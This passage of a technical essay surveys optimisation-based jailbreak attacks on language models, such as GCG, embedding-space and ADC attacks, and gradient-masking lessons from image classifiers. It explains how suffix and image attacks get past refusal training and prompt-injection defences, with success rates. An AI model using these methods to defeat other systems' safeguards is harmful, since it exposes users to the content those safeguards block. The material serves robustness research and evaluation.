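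The poor ordering mostly wastes computing time. On Llama 2, Li and colleagues ran GCG with a batch of 64 candidates and scored 58.2%, the average of two judges' harmfulness ratings. Sampling more heavily from the top of the gradient's ranking barely helped (59.2%), as expected if that ranking means little. Adding the distance penalty instead gave 63.9%, and both changes together gave 66.0%. All three variants also avoided testing the same suffix twice. Ordinary GCG scored 65.5%, about the same as the two changes combined, but tested eight times as many candidates.

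An improvement of eight points is far smaller than the gap between 22% and 70%. The distance penalty also may not work everywhere. In the *Claudini* benchmark, Faster-GCG did much worse than GCG, with an average loss of nearly 11, possibly because it adds a penalty of fixed weight to the gradient's scores and so works well only if the gradient is about the right size. GCG's ranking doesn't depend on the gradient's size. The benchmark may also have used an earlier version of Faster-GCG.

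GCG is also slow because it changes only one token per step, whereas ordinary gradient descent updates all variables at once. Jia, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, took the best single swaps in each batch, merged them one after another, and tested the combinations. Although this method still computed the gradient through the whole model, it raised success on Llama 2 from 54% to 72% with up to 1,000 steps and took almost no extra time per step.

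### Whether half a model has less curvature

Depth could make each swap riskier by adding curvature. For a single variable, suppose a layer computes *f*(*x*) = *x* + *r*(*x*) and the rest of the model turns the result into a loss *L*. The second derivative of the loss with respect to *x* is

*L*″(*f*) · (1 + *r*′(*x*))² + *L*′(*f*) · *r*″(*x*)

The curvature at a layer has two parts, the rescaled curvature of everything above it and the layer's own contribution. Cutting off the top 16 layers of Llama 2 removes 16 of these contributions. If the contributions mostly add up rather than cancel, GCG's estimates should be more accurate on half the model, and attacking that half would work better even though the full gradient was sound.

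These contributions may not accumulate, though, because they can have opposite signs and cancel, and a layer can shrink the curvature that comes from above it. The probe and the target string also have different curvature of their own. The formula alone doesn't determine which model is worse, so that has to be measured.

One way to test whether curvature or a noisy gradient causes the errors would be to move a suffix embedding 1%, 10% and then 100% of the way toward randomly chosen tokens, and compare the predicted and actual changes in loss for probes at half and full depth. If the predictions are equally good at both depths for a 1% move but much worse at full depth for a complete swap, curvature is the cause. If the full-depth predictions are already bad at 1%, the gradient itself is noisy, and smaller steps wouldn't help.

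### Attacks that don't need words

A cleaner way to separate depth from discreteness is to keep the whole model and let the attacker take steps of any size. An embedding-space attack does this by feeding the model vectors that correspond to no real tokens. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, placed a few such vectors after each harmful request and adjusted all of them at once:

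*e* ← *e* − *α* · sign(∇*L*)

Here *α* is the step size and *L* is the usual loss on an affirmative target string. The researchers put no limit on how far the vectors could move.

On Llama 2, the attack succeeded for 68.5% of requests when judged only by the first reply that began with the target, and for all of them when a success at any point during the search counted. Three other models also reached 100%, except that Vicuna reached 99.4% with a single adversarial vector. The attack needed nine steps on average to get an affirmative reply, whereas GCG's standard budget is 500 steps with 512 forward passes each.

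A reply counted as a success if it contained no refusal phrase, such as "sorry". This test can pass gibberish, and counting a success at any step gives the attack many chances to benefit from such errors. But the replies to attacked prompts also scored significantly higher for toxicity on Llama 2, and replies were more often toxic when the attack's loss was lower, so the attack was clearly doing more than producing gibberish that passed the test.

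So a gradient that has crossed all of Llama 2's layers can steer the model to comply in a few steps, which means the gradient can't be mostly zeros or point in random directions. It could still be very small, because the update uses only the sign of each entry. The result also provides little evidence about curvature over the distance of a token swap, since the attack never has to swap tokens.

There may also be no text that has the same effect as the vectors an attack finds. In Llama 2, an attack can adjust 4,096 numbers in each free vector but has only 32,000 choices for each free token. A model could in principle be easy to attack with vectors even if no text would work.

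### Pixels instead of tokens

Images give an attacker the same freedom through an ordinary input channel. A vision-language model converts a picture into vectors and passes them to a language model alongside the text. Carlini and colleagues tried to make such models reply to harmless conversations with a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens. They computed the gradient from the reply back to the pixels and ran up to 500 steps of gradient descent, starting from random noise. The attack succeeded every time on all four models they tested: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4.

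Mini GPT-4 is the most useful comparison because it is built around Vicuna, with Vicuna's weights frozen. When the researchers attacked Vicuna through text, placing 30 adversarial tokens after the question, the two methods they tried succeeded in 8% and 1% of cases. Attacking Mini GPT-4 through images succeeded in 100% of cases, although the gradient had to travel further, back through the language model and then the image encoder.

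The image attack went through a longer stack of layers than the text attacks, yet it worked perfectly while they mostly failed, so the length of the path can't have been the main obstacle. The attacks also differed in other ways. An image gives the attacker far more numbers to adjust than 30 tokens do, and forcing a short toxic phrase is not the same as getting a full answer to a harmful request. The text attacks were also weak, and GCG does far better on Vicuna.

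### Adversarial text that the optimisers missed

A text attack might fail because no adversarial text exists. Carlini and colleagues ruled this out for GPT-2 by finding the text first. They took a Wikipedia passage that GPT-2 almost always continues with the same token, as it continues "Barack" with "Obama". They then put every possible short sequence of tokens in front of the passage, or a million random ones if there were too many to try, and recorded the model's next token. Some sequence might make a rare token likely, as when "The first name [" comes before "Barack" and the likely next token is a closing bracket.

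The target was the rarest continuation, with a probability of about one in a million, and the optimisers had to find any sequence that produced it. The tests were constructed so that brute force had already solved every one. The researchers averaged the results over tests with 2, 5, 10 and 20 adversarial tokens, and ARCA, the better of the two optimisers, failed to solve almost nine in ten.

GPT-2 had no refusal training, so these missed solutions show that searches over discrete text can fail even on an undefended model. Carlini and colleagues combined this with their image results and conjectured that a better text attack would also break refusal-trained models, which GCG did within weeks.

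### Closing the gap gradually

If continuous attacks are easy and discrete ones are hard, an obvious plan is to optimise a continuous input and then convert it to text. GBDA was an early attempt at this. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) describes it as optimising a blend of tokens at each position through a randomised softmax. Soft-GCG later used a similar method. The difficult step is turning the blend back into text.

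Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, found that the loss rose sharply when they optimised a blend freely and then kept only the largest token at each position. A typical blend spreads its weight over many tokens, so the nearest real token is a long way off. Their method, ADC, shrinks the blend as the attack progresses. After each step it keeps only the *S* largest tokens at each position, where

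*S* = exp(number of target tokens that the model still gets wrong)

With eleven wrong tokens, *S* is larger than Llama 2's whole vocabulary, so there is no restriction. *S* falls to about 20 with three wrong tokens and 2.7 with one. At 2.7, 14 of the 20 positions keep three tokens and the other six keep two. When the model predicts the whole target correctly, *S* is 1 and the blend is ordinary text.

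ADC adjusts the tokens' shares directly instead of computing them from scores with a softmax. With a softmax, the gradient for a token's score is proportional to the token's current share. If that share is close to zero, so is the gradient, and the share grows back slowly even if the token would be useful.

On the 520 harmful AdvBench requests, ADC raised the success rate against Llama 2 from GCG's 53.8% to 96.2%, as judged by the HarmBench classifier, with slightly less computation. ADC kept the fixed target string and all 32 layers, and it still beat the half-model attack's 70% on AdvBench. Evidently, a good search can succeed despite the fixed target and full depth that seemed to hold GCG back.

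The gradual narrowing was essential. With *S* fixed at 1, success on Llama 2 was 29%, and with *S* fixed at 3 it was zero. Momentum, which combines the current gradient with those of earlier steps, mattered just as much. ADC's success rate was 96.2% at the default setting of 0.99, which gives weight to roughly the last hundred gradients, and 4% without momentum. Momentum also makes the steps longer, but that doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because success was still 83.8% when Hu and colleagues cut the learning rate by a factor of 100. Single gradients in this search seem to be very noisy, while their average seems to point in a useful direction. Hu and colleagues attribute the noise to the restriction on the blend, though the layers could contribute too.

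The paper also tests ADC+, which runs ADC from 8 starting points instead of 16 and, if that fails, runs 100 steps of GCG. The results below are for 200 HarmBench requests.

| Model | Layers | GCG | ADC+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 32 | 90% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 34.5% | 92% |
| Vicuna 13B | 40 | 87% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 28% | 56.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | 32 | 90.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B R2D2 | 32 | 0% | 26.5% |

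The Vicuna models in this table are fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, with the same layers and vocabulary. GCG succeeds about three times as often on them as on Meta's own chat models. Depth and the size of a token swap are essentially the same in each pair, so neither alone can explain the difference, which must come from training. Meta's training may have left fewer prompts that work, moved the starting point further from them, or made the loss harder to search.

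Results on Zephyr R2D2 show how misleading a failed search can be. The model's developers trained it specifically to resist token-level attacks, and GCG and AutoPrompt both had a 0% success rate against it. ADC+ succeeded on 26.5% of requests, while TAP, which uses a second language model to write persuasive prompts in plain English, succeeded on 76.5%. Even ADC+, the better gradient search, therefore found jailbreaks for only a fraction of the requests that had one.

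### Newer searches on a common test

Several later methods try other ways to close the gap between continuous optimisation and discrete tokens. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (2024) starts from the embedding-space attack of Schwinn and colleagues and adds a loss term that favours vectors it can convert back into real tokens. *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) optimises a blend of tokens. It multiplies each token's share by e^(−*ηg*), where *g* is its slope and *η* is the step size, and then rescales, so the shares stay positive and sum to one.

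Papers that introduce an attack usually find that it beats GCG. The *Claudini* benchmark compares attacks more neutrally by removing special goals and prompt templates and giving every method the same amount of computation. The last row is an attack that an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.6, designed after studying the published ones. Lower losses are better.

| Method | What it adjusts | Average loss, five models | Loss, Llama 2 7B |
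|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised relaxation | Free vectors | 16.48 | 13.53 |
| GBDA | Blends of tokens | 11.01 | 12.15 |
| ADC | Blends of tokens | 4.47 | 6.63 |
| Projected gradient descent | Blends of tokens | 4.44 | 3.54 |
| GCG | Single tokens | 4.43 | 4.15 |
| TAO-Attack's ranking by direction | Single tokens | 3.26 | 3.84 |
| Agent-designed version of ADC | Blends of tokens | 1.85 | 4.49 |

Working with blends does not guarantee success, since the two worst methods here also avoid discrete steps until late in the search. ADC is no better than GCG on average and worse on Llama 2, which seems to contradict its 96.2%. But Hu and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they tried to make Llama 2 produce an exact harmful string. ADC succeeded 32.6% of the time and GCG 41.3%, while ADC+ reached 75.4%. The continuous search apparently gets close quickly and then has trouble with the last few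 tokens, where testing single swaps works better. This matters less for a jailbreak, which can tolerate a slightly wrong opening.

The agent-designed attack does much better than GCG on three of the five models, slightly better on Gemma 2 2B and slightly worse on Llama 2. It also changes how the gradient passes back through the layers, so its advantage doesn't come from blends alone. The agent developed the attack on random targets, but it transferred to a different task on Meta-SecAlign-70B, an 80-layer model that Meta trained to ignore instructions hidden in documents. It forced the model to output the word "Hacked" in all 50 tests, compared with 82% for the best tuned version of an existing method. One word is an easy target, but the gradient had to pass through more than twice as many layers as Llama 2 7B has.

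## Masked gradients in image classifiers: how they were detected and what followed

Training can also make a gradient less useful for finding attacks. Researchers who attacked image classifiers found this problem years before GCG existed, and in several cases they worked out exactly how it arose.

An image classifier computes a score for each class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly to make the classifier pick the wrong class. Most tests limit the change to each colour value, often to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and report the classifier's accuracy on the attacked images. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. If a defence masks its gradients, accuracy stays high against one attack but falls sharply against another with the same limit.

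### Distillation and oversized scores

Defensive distillation seemed to cut the success of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. A developer first trains a network with a softmax that divides every score *z* by a constant *T*, called the temperature:

*pᵢ* = e^(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*zⱼ*/*T*)

The developer then trains a second network of the same size at the same *T*, using the first network's probabilities as labels. When the second network classifies new images, the developer sets *T* back to 1.

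Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that the last step caused most of the apparent protection. A network that trains with its scores divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. The average total size of the scores rose from 5.8 in an ordinary network to 482 in a distilled one. If an ordinary network scores the right class 3 points above another, the other class has about 5% of the right class's probability. With a lead of 300 points, that share falls to about 10⁻¹³⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the gradient also becomes zero.

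Carlini and Wagner's attack therefore used the scores directly. For a target class *t*, it minimised

max(maxᵢ≠ₜ *zᵢ* − *zₜ*, 0)

which keeps a slope of ordinary size until *t* has the highest score. The attack succeeded on every image. On average it had to change the images somewhat more than on ordinary networks, by about 25% for handwritten digits and 80% for CIFAR-10, but the changes were still small. In an earlier short paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), they had reached 96.4% mainly by shrinking the scores before the softmax.

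Rounding accounts for most of distillation's apparent robustness, but not quite all of it, because some attacks failed even with a usable gradient. An older attack that already used the scores failed because it gave equal weight to every change in a score, even for classes the classifier had no chance of choosing. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), who developed the defence, had reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also stopped an attack that takes a single large step along the gradient. Carlini and Wagner found that this attack still failed after they rescaled the scores, and they could not explain why.

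They also bypassed the defence without using its gradients. Adversarial images they made on an ordinary network fooled the distilled network too.

### Training against a single step

A distilled network has a flat gradient. Single-step adversarial training produced networks with large gradients that pointed the wrong way.

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked images with their correct labels. In principle, the developer looks for weights *θ* that minimise the loss under the worst permitted change *δ*:

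min over *θ* of the average of max over |*δ*| ≤ *ε* of *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*)

Finding the worst change takes a lot of computation, so early versions of adversarial training approximated it with one step along the gradient, *δ* = *ε* · sign(∇*L*). Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a model can reach a low training loss against this approximation in two ways. It can become robust, or its loss can become so curved around each training image that a single step no longer finds a harmful change. Nothing in the procedure favours robustness. The model's weights affect the attack as well as the defence, so training can lower the loss by weakening the attack.

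They tested Inception v3, a classifier for large photographs, with and without this training. The single-step attacks aimed at the least likely class.

| Attack | Error, ordinary model | Error, single-step training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step along the model's own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step along another model's gradient (Inception v4) | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two steps along its own gradient | 86.3% | 58.3% |
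| A small random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

On the ordinary model, the direct attack was much stronger than the transferred one, but training reversed that order. The last row shows that, near the original image, a random step helped the attack more than an extra gradient step did, even though the random step uses no information about the model.

The gradient's average size rose from 0.10 to 0.17, but the loss reached by a single step fell from 19% to 7% of the loss reached by a stronger attack, and the directions of the two attacks became almost unrelated. Training had made the gradient noisy, in the sense used for token swaps. Steps computed on the trained model also transferred poorly to ordinary models, so the gradient had lost information that would have been useful for attacking them.

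Part of the improvement was real. Training lowered the error rate under the transferred attack from 43.8% to 36.3%, but the gain looked about six times as large under the direct attack.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) reports a more extreme case. A small network trained against attacks that take one large step classified 71% of clean images correctly, but 88.5% of images altered by a single-step attack, so the attack was making the images easier to classify. The network's accuracy was zero against an attack that takes many small steps.

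To address this, Tramèr and colleagues took some of the training attacks from other, fixed models, so that the model being trained could not weaken those attacks. For Inception v3, this lowered the worst error under transferred attacks from 40.8% to about 34% and made the gradient more informative. Attacks that took several steps along the model's own gradient still broke it, so removing some of the masking did not make the model robust to an attacker who had its weights.

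### Nine defences from one conference

By 2018, developers routinely tested their defences against projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in many small steps along the gradient and moves it back within a set limit whenever the total change exceeds it. New defences seemed to withstand PGD. Athalye and colleagues examined nine that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, whose developers all claimed they could resist attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues developed new attacks that broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

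| Defence | Source of the bad gradient | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
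| Adversarial training with PGD | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | 15% |

The datasets and limits differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. Defense-GAN, for instance, handled only handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify than the images in the other rows.

Thermometer encoding is an example of a defence that shatters gradients. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 with ten levels. A tiny change in the colour usually changes none of the digits and occasionally flips one, so the gradient is zero or undefined. The defence's developers designed a special attack for such inputs, and accuracy stayed at 50% under this attack. Athalye and colleagues computed the gradient using a smooth approximation of the encoding, and accuracy fell to zero.

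The developers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy. The new attack reduced that to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the model having trained against the weak special attack, so it never learned to resist a strong one. There was already a sign of trouble in the original tests, where images transferred from another model had lowered accuracy to 67%.

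Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off some of the network's units each time it runs. Any one gradient belongs to a network that will not exist on the next run. The attacker's answer is to average. If *t* is a random choice from the defence's distribution, then

∇ E[*f*(*t*(*x*))] = E[∇*f*(*t*(*x*))]

so the mean of several sampled gradients estimates the gradient of the average behaviour. Ten samples per step were enough to bring accuracy to zero. The developers of random resizing had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". The same kind of averaging took their accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

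Before classifying an image, PixelDefend uses a generative model to "purify" it, pixel by pixel, into a more probable image nearby. To get the gradient of the whole process, an attacker has to differentiate through all those repeated passes, as if they formed one very deep network, and the gradient vanishes on the way. PixelDefend's developers doubted that anyone could attack the full system and reported 46% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used another approximation to avoid computing the purifier's gradient, and reduced accuracy to 9%.

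Attacks on Defense-GAN only partly succeeded. The defence replaces each image with the nearest one that a generator can produce. A perfect version would leave the generator's own images unchanged, so in theory an attacker can search among them for adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues found such examples, but the real defence searches for the nearest image imperfectly and altered them enough to make the attack fail. A second attack succeeded 45% of the time.

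Attackers did not have to repair a gradient to defeat local intrinsic dimensionality, a method for detecting adversarial images that its inventors did not present as a defence. It missed adversarial examples made to be misclassified with high confidence, even when the attacker ignored the detector.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five kinds of result that suggest gradients are masked. In each, an attack does worse than it should, given what it is allowed to do.

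- A single-step attack beats an iterative one. The iterative attack has the same information and can correct its course, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck.
- An attack without access to the weights beats one with access. An attacker who has the weights can also run any attack that doesn't need them. A worse result means that the gradient is leading the search astray.
- An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a ship. Solutions certainly exist, so the search is at fault.
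- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. A useful gradient should beat 100,000 blind guesses.
- A larger limit doesn't raise the success rate. Every change that the small limit allows is also allowed under the large one, and many more besides, so success should climb.

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) has a longer list, which adds that more steps should help an attack and that a direct attack should beat one transferred from a similar substitute model. The half-model attack on Llama 2 most resembles a violation of that last rule.

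Boenisch and colleagues found signs of masking in a model that nobody had meant to defend against attack. They studied training with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one training example by capping each example's influence on the weights and adding noise. An earlier study had concluded that some settings also made models more robust. With heavy noise and a high cap, Boenisch and colleagues found that PGD's success rate on one network levelled off after about ten steps without reaching 100%, even though their limit on the change to each image was very generous. A second network design with the same settings showed no such plateau. Masking can evidently be a side effect of training for another purpose, and it can depend on details of the network.

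The signs can reveal masking, but their absence doesn't rule it out. Networks trained on single-step attacks don't show the first sign, because iterative attacks do far better on them than single-step ones. Gomes therefore proposes another sign, a large gap in success between a single-step attack and stronger ones.

### Searching without the gradient

If the gradient is suspect, an obvious check is to attack without it. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define a model's obscurity to an attack as the difference between two losses:

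obscurity = loss under the worst permitted input − loss under the input the attack finds

Nobody can compute the first term exactly, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on it, and so on the obscurity.

Their stronger attack estimates a slope from two ordinary runs of the model. It draws a random vector *v* of plus and minus ones, moves the image a distance *d* along *v* in both directions, and computes

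*g* = *v* · [*L*(*x* + *dv*) − *L*(*x* − *dv*)] / (2*d*)

Then it averages many such estimates. The method, called SPSA, works on defences that have no gradient. It can also smooth out small ripples, because *d* is a finite distance. In the earlier example of a bowl with a fine ripple, *L*(*x*) = *x*² + 0.1 sin(100*x*), the exact slope at *x* = 1.03 is −5.8, which has the wrong sign. With *d* = 0.5, the estimate is 2.1, almost exactly the slope of the bowl without the ripple.

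Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to reduce the accuracy of an image-denoising defence from 75% to zero. SPSA brought PixelDefend below 10% and random resizing below 1%, close to what Athalye and colleagues found for the same defences by repairing the gradients. Uesato and colleagues also describe a model that lost almost no accuracy to a transferred attack although its true accuracy under attack was zero, so a failed transfer attack is poor evidence of robustness.

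Researchers soon also used SPSA to support claims of robustness. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD for an adversarially trained model, and cites the similar results as evidence against masking. This inference is reasonable, but Gomes's measurements show that similar results can be misleading. The figures below are accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8.

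| Training | Single step | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step adversarial training (unstable run) | 73% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Ordinary training with clipped gradients | 54% | 11.5% | 41% | 0% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 76% | 73.5% | 73% | 39% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 35% | 29.5% | 39% | 27.5% |

AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, was the strongest test in the study. SPSA exposed the masking in the first model. On the second, it did worse than PGD and failed to reveal that the model had no robustness at all, perhaps because Gomes ran it for only 15 rounds. On the third, PGD and SPSA gave nearly the same accuracy, and both were wrong by more than 30 points. That model showed other symptoms of masking, though. Doubling the limit on perturbation size lowered its accuracy under PGD by only 3.5 points, and PGD with no limit still failed on 4% of images.

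### Two slopes that work against each other

In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) explain what probably went wrong with adversarial interpolation, which trains on attacked images with altered labels. Attacks often maximise a margin, which is the highest wrong-class score minus the right class's score. The margin's gradient is the sum of two gradients, one for each score, and these can point in opposite directions.

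Suppose that moving right lowers the correct class's score by 3 per unit, while moving left raises a rival's score by 1 per unit. The sum of the two slopes points right, so the attack moves right. If the correct class's score soon stops falling, the attack ends there with the image still correctly classified. Had it moved left, the rival's score might have kept rising until it overtook the correct class's. The attack fails even though neither slope is flat, random or wrong, because the larger slope outweighs the one that could have led to a misclassification.

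Ma and colleagues' attack uses only one of the two terms for its first 20 steps, then the full margin for the next 80. It alternates between the two terms across restarts. They tried it on 17 adversarially trained models. For six, accuracy was more than 2 points lower than under the best other single attack that didn't try each wrong class in turn. For some of them, accuracy was lower than under PGD by a much larger margin.

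| Defence | PGD | Ma and colleagues' attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.1% | 45.1% | 36.5% |
| Feature scattering | 69.4% | 42.2% | 36.7% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.2% | 39.4% | 36.6% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.6% | 39.9% | 34.2% |
| Robust WideResNet | 65.0% | 62.9% | 62.5% |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.3% | 44.7% | 44.5% |

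Adversarial interpolation would rank as the best of the 17 if PGD were the only attack used. Under Ma and colleagues' attack, it does about as well as standard adversarial training, which its developers wanted to improve on. Under AutoAttack, it scores 8 points lower than standard adversarial training.

Ma and colleagues also tested label smoothing as a cause, since the three defences with the largest drops all use it. Label smoothing moves part of each training label's weight from the right class to the wrong ones, which pushes the wrong classes toward equal scores and shrinks their gradients. When Ma and colleagues added it to standard adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose from 45.3% to 51.2%, while accuracy under their own attack fell from 44.7% to 44.5%. The apparent gain of about six points came entirely from making PGD less effective. Because they changed only the labels, this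 is some of the cleanest evidence that an ordinary training choice can mask gradients.

### A standard battery of attacks

The last column of both tables comes from AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. They wanted a test that a defence's developers could not weaken by choosing bad settings, so they fixed every setting. An image counts as correctly classified only if the classifier still labels it correctly under all four attacks.

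Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that reduce their step size according to progress. One uses the usual loss. The other uses a loss that, as *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE* (2024) notes, stays the same when all the scores are shifted or rescaled, so the trick behind defensive distillation has no effect on it. The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the classification, and the fourth searches at random without gradients. Croce and Hein found that some of the attacks failed badly on certain defences, but at least one always worked well. Attacks with similar average success also tend to succeed on different images, which makes the combination stronger than any single attack.

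AutoAttack became the basis of RobustBench, a public ranking that covered more than 120 defences by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). AutoAttack seems to catch imbalanced gradients fairly well, although it wasn't designed to. When Ma and colleagues combined their own attacks in a similar way, accuracy was at most 0.4 points lower than under AutoAttack.

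A fixed battery still can't account for every defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports breaking thirteen defences whose developers had tested them with adaptive attacks that were too weak. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without considering what had to change for the new one.

### Attacking from the inner layers

The closest precedent for the half-model attack on Llama 2 is Yu, Gao and Xu's *LAFEAT* (2021). They froze a defended image classifier, trained a small new classifier on the output of each of its inner blocks, and attacked the new classifiers. Then they tested the resulting images on the original model. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues follow the same steps but use a probe instead of the new classifier and GCG instead of PGD.

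In a preliminary experiment, Yu and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD against one block at a time in seven defended models. Images made against an early block often fooled the complete model, even when the model had held up well against PGD on its output. Their explanation is that later layers can't build correct high-level features from wrong low-level ones, so an early error grows as it passes through the network. They also note that the output can be flat with respect to the image while the inner features are not.

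The finished attack uses all the blocks together. If *hₗ* is the new classifier on block *l* and *zₗ* is that block's output, it maximises

*L*(Σₗ *λₗ* *hₗ*(*zₗ*), *y*)

where the weights *λₗ* add up to one. It also includes momentum, a schedule of shrinking steps and a different loss, so its overall strength doesn't measure the value of the inner layers. The preliminary experiment is better evidence for that, since it changes little besides the place of attack.

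Even there, something other than depth may have helped. Three of the seven models used feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and sensible adversarial training, all of which Ma and colleagues found to have imbalanced gradients at the output. Yu and colleagues trained their new classifiers without the defences' special losses or smoothed labels, so an attack on an inner block avoided the distorted output scores as well as the later layers. On Llama 2, a newly trained probe on top of all the layers gave no such benefit, so replacing the output can't fully explain the result there.

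Attacking inner layers gave less of an advantage where the robustness was real. LAFEAT only matched the best published attack on TRADES, an adversarially trained model whose accuracy had held up under many attacks. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) had similarly found that the inner layers of such models were still easy to disrupt, but that an attack on the image that exploited this was only about as strong as PGD. The image results suggest that when attacking a part works much better than attacking the whole, there is a problem with the direct attack on the whole.

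### The defence that survived

Adversarial training with PGD held up against these attacks. Athalye and colleagues could not lower its accuracy below the reported 47%, and they saw no sign of obfuscated gradients. SPSA did not do meaningfully better. Ma and colleagues trained their own version and measured 45.3% accuracy under PGD and 44.5% under AutoAttack, so years of work on stronger attacks had lowered that model's accuracy by less than one further point. The best model in their comparison, a later refinement of the method, kept 62.5%.

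PGD training differs from single-step training mainly in using a stronger attack. Bending the loss near each image is enough to defeat one large step, but many small steps can follow the bend. To resist them, the boundary between classes generally has to move further from the images. Gomes's PGD-trained model shows the resulting pattern, with 35% accuracy under a single-step attack, 29.5% under PGD and 27.5% under AutoAttack. PGD always succeeded when the size of the perturbation was not limited.

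Attackers still fool the standard model on more than half of all images, and the training somewhat lowers its accuracy on clean ones. Athalye and colleagues add that the method protects mainly against the kind of change used in training and had proved hard to apply to large photographs.

Some models really are robust, so an attack may often fail even when gradients are not masked. Under PGD, a model trained with standard adversarial training kept 45% accuracy and one trained with adversarial interpolation kept 73%, but neither number alone shows whether gradients were masked. Only the stronger attacks could distinguish the two cases. They found adversarial images that PGD had missed in one model, but almost none in the other.

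## Surrogate gradients, from image models to language models

Several of the attacks that broke masked image defences used surrogate gradients, which are deliberately incorrect gradients taken from a substitute model or an altered backward pass. Researchers later found that surrogate gradients can also help against networks whose true gradient is easy to compute, including Llama 2.

A wrong gradient can be more useful than the true one because the true one describes only very small changes. For example, an attacker might want a rectifier, max(*x*, 0), to output 2, so the loss is ½(max(*x*, 0) − 2)². At *x* = −1 the output is zero and stays zero if *x* changes slightly, so the true slope is zero and gradient descent can't move *x*. If the attacker calculates the slope as though the unit were switched on, the result is −2. That slope is wrong at *x* = −1, but following it increases *x*, and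 once *x* is positive the two slopes agree.

### Replacing one step on the way back

Athalye and colleagues call their version backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defence passes each image through a function *g* before the classifier *f* receives it, and *g* has no useful derivative. If *g* changes images only slightly, its output is close to its input, so an attacker can treat its derivative as 1:

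∇ₓ *f*(*g*(*x*)) ≈ ∇*f*, evaluated at *g*(*x*)

The general method works for any troublesome layer. The attacker finds a smooth function that gives similar outputs, runs the real layer on the forward pass, and differentiates the smooth function on the backward pass.

The approximation must be used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both directions, their attack on PixelDefend failed completely and their attack on thermometer encoding became many times less effective. An attacker who uses the approximation in both passes is optimising against a different model. Keeping the real layer in the forward pass means that each step starts from what the defended model computes, so later steps can correct earlier mistakes. BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each step is slightly inaccurate.

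In a footnote, Athalye and colleagues add that BPDA can provide a more useful gradient even for a network that is already differentiable. The best-known examples come from work on transferring adversarial images to models whose weights are secret.

### Favouring the short routes

In a network with residual connections, the gradient can pass through each layer's computation, called the residual module, or go around it through the skip connection. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, proposed the Skip Gradient Method, which multiplies the gradient by a constant *γ* between 0 and 1 whenever it passes through a module. If *fₖ* is the *k*-th module, *zₖ* is its output added to the stream and *L* is the loss, the altered gradient is

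∇*L* = ∂*L*/∂*z*(top) · ∏ₖ (1 + *γ* ∂*fₖ*/∂*zₖ₋₁*)

With *γ* = 1 this is the true gradient. The method adds almost no computation and leaves the forward pass alone.

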